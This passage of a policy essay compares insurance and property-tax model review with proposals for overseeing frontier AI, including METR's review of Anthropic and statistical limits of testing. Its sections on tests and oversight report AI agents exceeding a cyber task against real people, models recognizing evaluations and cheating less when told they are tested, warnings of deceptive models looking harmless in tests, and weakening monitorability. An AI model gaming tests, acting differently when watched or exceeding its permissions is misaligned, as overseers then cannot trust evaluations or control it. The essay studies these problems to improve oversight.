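| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
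| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU can fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. A $1 million fine would be about 0.005% of that company's revenue, so California's law probably works mostly through embarrassment and the risk that a published promise will be cited in a lawsuit. In both states, only the attorney general can seek the penalties.

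Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### Testers without legal powers

Most outside testing depends on agreements with the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release, although no law requires companies to allow this. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects covered as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people.

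METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether companies could control them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. In 2026 it published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking each company's internal system for monitoring its own agents, and found new weaknesses both times. A reviewer who read only the company's description of its system would probably have missed them.

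In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). No company had to delay a release in the meantime, because none of these laws makes release depend on a test.

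METR had two security incidents earlier in the year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Companies will look closely at METR's security record before they share confidential information with it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside review of 2026 was METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company's precautions may not keep up if its models improve much faster than expected.

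The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from August 12 to October 29 on estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed staffing, computing power, employee surveys, and test scores for released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

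METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from many capability tests. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR got only 1.4 times when it used models from all developers. It suggested the gap might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

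METR also guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 7 of the 9 extra points in the example, but it called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omits that the result applies to well-specified tasks. This limit is important because such tasks have clear answers and much research does not. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup factor were near 1.3 or 3.

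### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, quoted in the report, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

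Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help a competitor do the same, which would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how many would be justified on safety grounds alone.

METR could see the redacted evidence, but the public could not. Florida's commission handles trade secrets the same way. However, the commission can compel a modeller to disclose its secrets and then vote on the model, while METR saw what Anthropic agreed to share and could only publish an opinion. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers are relying on its judgment where another expert might have judged differently.

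### The company's own report

METR also reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and had a private version to compare with the public one.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

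The public sentence was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.1. Only someone with the private version could see how close the company was to the threshold.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets this threshold and assesses its own models against it. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automated research among the changes to its policy.

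METR had raised similar objections in May about the previous report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this conclusion. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on a staff survey, and METR criticized the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

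In these reviews, METR found a miscount, questioned a survey and compared two versions of a claim, as a good insurance reviewer does with an objection letter. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, and if an answer was unsatisfactory, METR could do no more than publish its disagreement.

### Models that recognize a test

All of these checks use test results, and a test predicts behavior only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

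In one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, or suspect a test and still behave normally. Anthropic's own, narrower measure counts audit transcripts in which reviewers find signs inside the model that it treats the situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

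Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of those it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Testers will see misbehavior in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of tests, about a fifth of the rate in ordinary tasks. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

A test could also exaggerate the danger, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do something in it that it would not do to a real person. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5.2 showed this awareness but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

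An informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut, but in 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

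Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognize tests could look harmless during them and behave differently afterward. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, not just its answers. None of the three laws gives private testers such access, although the AI Office could demand it for its own evaluations.

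A hurricane model computes the same loss for a reviewer as for a client, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. The nearest parallel in property tax is sales chasing, in which assessors adjust the values of sold homes to match their sale prices. A state can detect this by comparing sold and unsold homes. AI testers have a harder job because they also need to know how the model behaves when it detects no sign of a test.

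### How fast the models change

A review also goes out of date when the company releases the next model. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. By December 2, just over five months later, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. California took almost seven months to examine Verisk's wildfire model, and its determination lasts four years.

Anthropic's releases show the same mismatch more sharply. METR's review of the August risk report, which covered models as of July 15, came out on November 5. METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22. By November 11, Mowshowitz (2026) was already examining Anthropic's safety document for the models after Opus 5.5 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

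Individual findings can become outdated even sooner. Four days after peralice wrote about how often models keep cheating when it is obvious that someone is testing them, Fable 5.2 became the first exception.

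## Which review features would carry over to general-purpose AI

This table sets the insurance and property tax reviews beside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. RMS's five-year forecast belongs in the first row.

| Case | What reviewers check | When | Who checks | Standard | Public | Who may object | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida hurricane models | The model | Before insurers use it | Expert commission and Professional Team | 38 published standards | Submission and loss costs, minus trade secrets | The modeller | Insurers can't use it; RMS dropped its forecast |
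| Pricing models in rate filings | Prices and the model behind them | Before or after use, depending on the state | State department, sometimes with NAIC staff | Three legal tests | Varies by state | Mostly the insurer | Objections, changes or disapproval |
| Allstate's pricing plan | One plan, filed in many states | Before or after use | Each state alone | Unfair discrimination | One detailed customer table, in Maryland | Regulators; Texas customers sued and lost | Some states refused it, others let it run |
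| California wildfire models and home rates | The model, then each rate | Before use | Model Advisor, then the commissioner | Published checklist and rate law | Required model information, once an insurer files | Any intervenor, who may recover fees | More questions or a lower rate |
| Insurers' AI systems | Governance; in Colorado's draft, gaps between groups | Mostly after use | The insurer, then examiners | A 5-point gap in Colorado's draft; none in the pilot | Almost nothing | The insurer | Further study or questions |
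| Ohio property values | Finished values | Before tax bills | State tax commissioner | Closeness to sale prices | Values and ordered changes | County auditor | A percentage change |
| Cook County home values | Finished values; since 2019, also the model | After values are set | State, then outside researchers | Assessment level and fairness | Code and data since 2019 | Owners, by appeal | A state multiplier, which left the bias in place |
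| General-purpose AI in the EU | The company's risk report | Around release | AI Office | The company's own framework, under a code of practice | At most a summary | Companies that build on the model may complain | Fines, restrictions or, in extreme cases, a recall |

Nine features account for most of what worked in the older reviews. No review had all nine, and general-purpose AI meets the conditions for some features much better than for others.

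### A named use

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepts a model for one purpose, projecting insured hurricane losses to Florida homes for rate filings. If a modeller also builds a flood model, the commission reviews it separately under different standards, and passing one review has no bearing on the other.

A narrow use makes it possible to write standards, but writing them takes time. The Legislature asked for flood standards in 2014, and the commission adopted them in June 2017, even though it had been reviewing hurricane models for about twenty years. At three years per use, a regulator with ten teams working at once would need 30 years to write standards for 100 uses of AI.

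A general-purpose model has no specified use, and its developer may not know what other companies will build with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites uncertainty about the effects of these later uses, and the variety of ways to release a model, as reasons release decisions are hard.

Review can be adapted to general-purpose AI in two ways. The company that builds a product on the model can name the product's use, so that an insurer whose chatbot answers coverage questions has to show that its answers are correct. Or the developer can list a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and test for those. Neither approach covers everything people do with the model, but each gives reviewers a question they can answer.

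### An outcome to check against

Sale prices work well as a check on estimated property values because they arrive often, come from someone other than the assessor, and are in the same unit as the estimate. Insurance claims arrive more slowly but otherwise have the same advantages. Florida requires insurers to give the state loss and exposure data for the public hurricane model within 30 days of a written request (*Fla. Stat. 627.06281*).

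Some uses of AI produce outcome data almost as good as insurance claims or property sale prices. A program passes or fails its tests, and investigators eventually learn which flagged insurance claims were fraudulent. But when a model gives advice, nobody may ever find out that an answer was wrong. Usually only the developer or the product company has a record of the conversation, and that record may be private.

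Regulators could require product companies to report a few outcomes, such as how many automated decisions a person later reversed. They would also need the total number of decisions, since 400 reversals is 20% of 2,000 decisions but only 0.02% of 2 million. Reversals alone would still mislead, because they depend on who complains. In Cook County, owners of expensive homes appealed most, although the assessment model already favored them. So someone would have to check a random sample of decisions, including ones that drew no complaint.

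The best check on sales chasing, using later sales, also carries over fairly directly to AI. A tester can use questions written after the developer finished training the model, which the model can't have memorized.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Outcome data is the most direct evidence of that kind, but it is weakest for the rarest and worst harms. As with hurricanes, waiting for enough such harms to judge the model would defeat the purpose of reviewing it.

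### Public standards, revised on a schedule

Florida's commission published its current standards for hurricane models a year before the modellers' deadline, so competing modellers knew the requirements in advance and faced the same ones. The commission must also revise the standards every odd-numbered year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The US government has started from nearly the opposite position. A June 2026 executive order tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities, and the results determine which models count as a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Some secrecy makes sense because a cyber test may contain working attack methods, and a developer could train a model on published questions.

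A regulator can keep its test questions secret and still publish the standard, including the dangers it tests for, the number of questions, the pass mark and the rules for retesting. Florida similarly publishes its audit items but lets reviewers choose which code to inspect during the visit.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, is closer to Florida's approach. It would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The levels, modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels, would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

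A two-year revision cycle would be too slow for the tests, because benchmarks stop being useful once every leading model scores near the top. A sensible compromise is to keep the categories and procedures stable for a year or two, so that companies can plan, and to replace the questions with each major release.

### Two-tier disclosure

Modellers disclose trade secrets to Florida's reviewers because the law protects those secrets and because insurers can't use a model that the commission hasn't accepted. At the end of a visit, reviewers must attest that they have deleted secret files and notes from their computers, and stealing a trade secret can be a felony in Florida.

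Confidential review carries over well because AI developers have secrets worth protecting. Some of what an AI reviewer learns, though, would be dangerous as well as commercially valuable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Reviewers should therefore work on the developer's own systems where they can, and take away as little information as possible.

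Florida has no neutral official to judge claims of secrecy, and AI regulators should appoint one. This official could read each redacted passage and label the reason for withholding it as safety or commercial. Readers would then know if, say, 70 of the 100 redactions in a report were purely commercial.

AI also needs a middle tier of disclosure. A hospital or insurer that builds on a model needs more detail than the public gets, such as the model's failure rate on medical or coverage questions, but it doesn't need to know the training method.

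### On-site experts

Florida's Professional Team has eleven members and only a handful of models to inspect. It can demand data and code, and it watches the model run. An AI developer could also provide data and code and run its model for reviewers, so the limits on a similar review are mainly access and the supply of qualified reviewers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements, one release at a time. They consider people who can test these models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, because the expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

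A visit every two years would also miss too much, since some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before any release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes stationing independent examiners inside AI developers. It notes that the Pentagon already places staff from its contract management agency in weapons makers' plants to watch the work as it happens.

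Permanent examiners would see more than visitors, but they would also get to know the staff and might hope to work for the developer. Regulators could rotate examiners between companies and bring in a separate team for the largest decisions. Watching the model run would reveal less than it does in Florida, since an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. Examiners would learn more from the developer's logs of ordinary use and from its internal monitoring.

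### Signed certification

When an engineer or actuary signs a form in Florida, the signature carries weight because professional standards back it. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) quotes two of the actuarial standards. Under one, another qualified actuary should be able to judge from the report whether the work was reasonable. The other requires actuaries to make reasonable efforts to confirm that a model's structure, data, controls and testing suit its purpose.

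AI safety has no comparable licensed profession. A tester who signs a statement that a model is "safe" has no license to lose, and the word is so vague that the statement would be hard to disprove.

Signatures could still be useful if they covered facts an examiner can check. A senior officer could certify that the version tested is the version on sale, that the report lists every safety test the company ran, and that nobody changed the results. The complete list of tests matters most, because a company that runs twenty tests and reports only the best five misleads readers even if each reported result is accurate. Insurance reviewers should ask for the variables an insurer tried and discarded for the same reason.

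### Change control and the cost of a 1% threshold

Florida suspends a hurricane model if the loss cost in any ZIP code changes by more than 1%. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a limit on how much its failure rate on a fixed set of test prompts may change. For example, a regulator might want to know whether an update has raised the failure rate from 5% to 6%.

If each version answers its own random sample of prompts, the number needed for each version is

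n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.06. The value z₁ = 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which means that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The value z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. So

n = (2.80)² × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ (0.01)² = 7.84 × 0.1039 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 8,100

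Grading the answers is manageable if a computer can do it. If a person needs five minutes for each answer, grading takes 675 hours per version.

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the two versions will probably fail on mostly the same ones. If only the old version fails on 2% of prompts and only the new version fails on 3%, about 3,900 prompts are enough.

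This is also a much looser rule than Florida's. A rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% is one percentage point, but it means 20% more failures. Florida's 1% is relative, so applying the same rule to AI would require distinguishing a 5.00% failure rate from 5.05%, which takes about 3 million prompts per version by the formula above. Florida's strict rule is practical because a hurricane model's loss cost is a computed number that a reviewer can reproduce, whereas a failure rate is an estimate from a sample.

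Passing the looser test would still be little evidence of how a model performs in untested uses. Every insured house in Florida is in some ZIP code, so comparing all the ZIP codes covers everything the commission approved the model to do, but no list of prompts covers everything people might ask a chatbot. If an update raised the failure rate on questions about drug doses from 2% to 20%, a test with no such questions would not detect the change. If those questions made up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.18 percentage points, and the model would probably pass.

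Testing can miss rare failures even in the uses it covers. A dangerous answer that appears once in 100,000 requests has only about an 8% chance of showing up in a test of 8,100 prompts. At a million requests a day, it would appear about ten times.

If a regulator set a separate threshold for each category of use, testing 50 categories at 8,100 prompts each would take 405,000 prompts per version. At a 5% false alarm rate, the tests would also falsely flag two or three categories on average after each update, even if none had changed. The regulator would have to choose a few categories where an error does serious damage, and respond to an alarm with a second test rather than suspension.

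Florida's reporting requirement carries over more easily than its threshold. An AI developer could report every change to the model and its standing instructions, tools and safety filters. Florida also treats a model on two software platforms as equivalent only if the results almost exactly match. Developers sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and a compressed copy should count as a different version until tests show otherwise.

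### Paid challengers

California's intervenors are effective because they have a legal right to documents, a proceeding to take part in, and a chance of payment. None of these exists in the same form for AI. Outside researchers find faults in models, but they need the developer's permission or are limited to what they can try on the public version.

A regulator could pay researchers who show that a particular version of a model fails in a way the developer's report doesn't cover. Whether a failure can be reproduced is a clearer test than whether someone made a "substantial contribution" to a rate decision, and payment wouldn't need to wait for a hearing. A levy on developers could fund the payments, as long as someone else decides who gets them. Researchers would also need legal protection, since a company's terms of use may forbid attempts to make its model misbehave.

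Unlike California, AI regulators should pay for outside work on the model itself, before release. They should also pay some people to repeat the developer's tests. Paying only for new failures would produce a long list of failures but wouldn't show how common each one is.

### Published results

Publication worked in Cook County because the assessor released the model's input data and the values it produced, so a researcher could compare those values with sale prices. AI developers publish many test results, but each chooses its own tests and methods, so their results are hard to compare.

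Uniform reporting would fix part of this with little extra work. For each model version, a developer could state who ran each test, when, on how many prompts, and with what uncertainty. A 5% failure rate from 100 prompts is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. With 8,100 prompts, the range narrows to about 4.5% to 5.5%. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy complain that the uncertainty in results for leading models often goes unreported.

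Regulators should also publish their own decisions, including refusals and the reasons for them. Other states could easily miss Maryland's rejection of Allstate's plan because it wasn't in the public record.

Audits can support useful comparison only after other work, such as setting standards, is done. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the proposal lists obligations that actually form "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Florida's commission set standards before it reviewed models. Without a standard, an auditor can only report whether a company did what it said it would do.

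### Approving the model or approving its uses

Proposals to review AI models before release usually borrow from aviation, drugs, nuclear power or finance, not from insurance. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on AI, wants a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). He said drug companies must convince the FDA before selling a new drug, at a cost of about $1 billion, and that AI should face at least that requirement (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

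Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the Federal Aviation Administration as a template. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he explains that Anthropic earlier supported only transparency rules because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He now thinks the risks are clear enough. Under Anthropic's proposal, an outside party would test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the government could block or reverse its release.

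*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval system for AI would be lawful in the United States even if the First Amendment protects what language models write, because developers would have enough legal safeguards to contest a decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing such a system in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval for some runs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on December 4, 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the covered systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

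The alternative is to regulate AI where people use it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) starts from the view that existing laws should govern AI applications within each industry. Lorica thinks it is more practical to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors than to ban self-improving AI, which would be hard to define. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model is safe enough.

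The insurance and property tax cases largely support reviewing general-purpose AI one use at a time. The reviewer then knows what the model is being used for, often has outcome data, and already knows the field. An insurance department, for example, can tell whether a chatbot has explained a deductible correctly. The same model might be good at that and poor at summarizing medical records, so a single verdict on the model would be too strict for one use or too lenient for the other.

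Amodei replies that some risks come from the model itself. His proposal covers four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. No industry regulator oversees a person who uses a chatbot to write an attack on a hospital's computers. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it, before it has any approved use. If each regulator reviewed only its own industry's products, dozens would examine the same underlying model, each with little access to it.

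This reply is convincing for those four risks but not much beyond them, because it leaves open how a central agency could decide whether a model is good enough to screen job applicants or price insurance. Florida's division of labor between its commission and its insurance regulator would suit AI better than a single approval. One national body could test for a few severe dangers, and the regulators of insurance, medicine and other fields could review the products in their own fields.

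The main risk of this arrangement is that people would overestimate what the national body's approval means. Under the filed-rate doctrine, an approved rate can protect an insurer from lawsuits by its customers even if the review was weak. A law that creates an approval process for AI should therefore state that approval is no defense in a lawsuit over a use the reviewers never tested.

The United States may already have a form of AI model approval without the procedure that accompanies insurance rate review. The June 2026 order says that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Ten days after it was signed, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, ending public access to them. The Center for American Progress (2026) argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system. When a state refuses an insurer's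 rate, the insurer can at least point to a legal test that existed before it filed. If the government will block models anyway, a written standard and a right to appeal would protect developers as well as the public.

### Who would do the reviewing

Reviewers have struggled even with models simpler than general-purpose AI. In a 2017 NAIC survey described in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, regulators most often named complex filings or a lack of resources or expertise as the obstacle to reviewing pricing models. METR's study of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year to answer one question.

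Amodei suggests that the government could authorize and inspect private evaluators instead of doing all the testing itself. This would add reviewers quickly, since private groups can pay them more than an agency can. But if developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid for the ratings. As a simple precaution, the regulator could assign the evaluator and collect the fee.

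Capture can also happen through the people who write the rules. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and a federal agency oversees. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note concerns that public members can acquire conflicts of interest. The three propose funding the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry and using the companies' money for shared testing equipment.

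Amodei and Hassabis both run companies that their proposals would regulate, so the rules they favor may also suit those companies, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong. A fixed testing cost would weigh more on smaller companies. At $5 million per model, testing would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, and 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. A regulator could scale the fee to revenue to avoid protecting the largest companies. Neglect can also weaken a reviewer as much as capture does. Florida's commission had five of its twelve seats empty without any company having corrupted it.

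### How long a review can take

The June order lets companies give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, an earlier version allowed 90 days. The firm adds that the wider release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Hassabis's proposal also limits review to 30 days, and would make it voluntary at first and a condition of US release later.

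If a developer replaces its best model every three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of that time. The delay hurts users as well as the company, particularly when the new model is safer than the old one. But companies already accept some delay voluntarily. IT之家 reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised concerns about whether it obeyed users and stayed within its permissions.

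Without a firm deadline, an insurance review can take as long as State Farm's, which lasted almost 25 months. But if models are approved automatically at the deadline, an overworked agency ends up approving models that nobody has read. A better rule for AI would allow release after 30 days with the model labeled "not reviewed", unless the regulator gives written reasons for an extension. Hospitals, insurers and government buyers could then decide whether to wait for a review. The regulator would also need the power to pause the 30-day period for the few models that early tests show to be dangerous.

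### What one state can do alone

A state has strong leverage over insurers because they need its license and the houses they insure can't move. Even so, many insurers stopped selling new home policies in California when they thought the rules kept prices too low. AI developers need no state license, and if a state blocks a model, its residents may still be able to reach it through an internet connection elsewhere. Blocking a model could give a large state some influence over the developer, but in a small state it would mostly deprive residents of the model.

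Disclosure rules are much harder to escape. Once a developer publishes a report for California, people in other states can read it too. A state can also control AI through the businesses it licenses. Its insurance department could bar insurers from using a model whose developer won't answer questions. If several states did this together, the developer would risk losing the insurance industry's business.

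States would need to pool their findings for this to work. The NAIC's reviewers used to write reports comparing an insurer's model in one state with the version reviewed in another, the kind of check that could have helped with Allstate's plan. In the June 2025 draft of its manual, the NAIC said its limited resources meant staff would now write these reports only if they had time within 30 days of a request.
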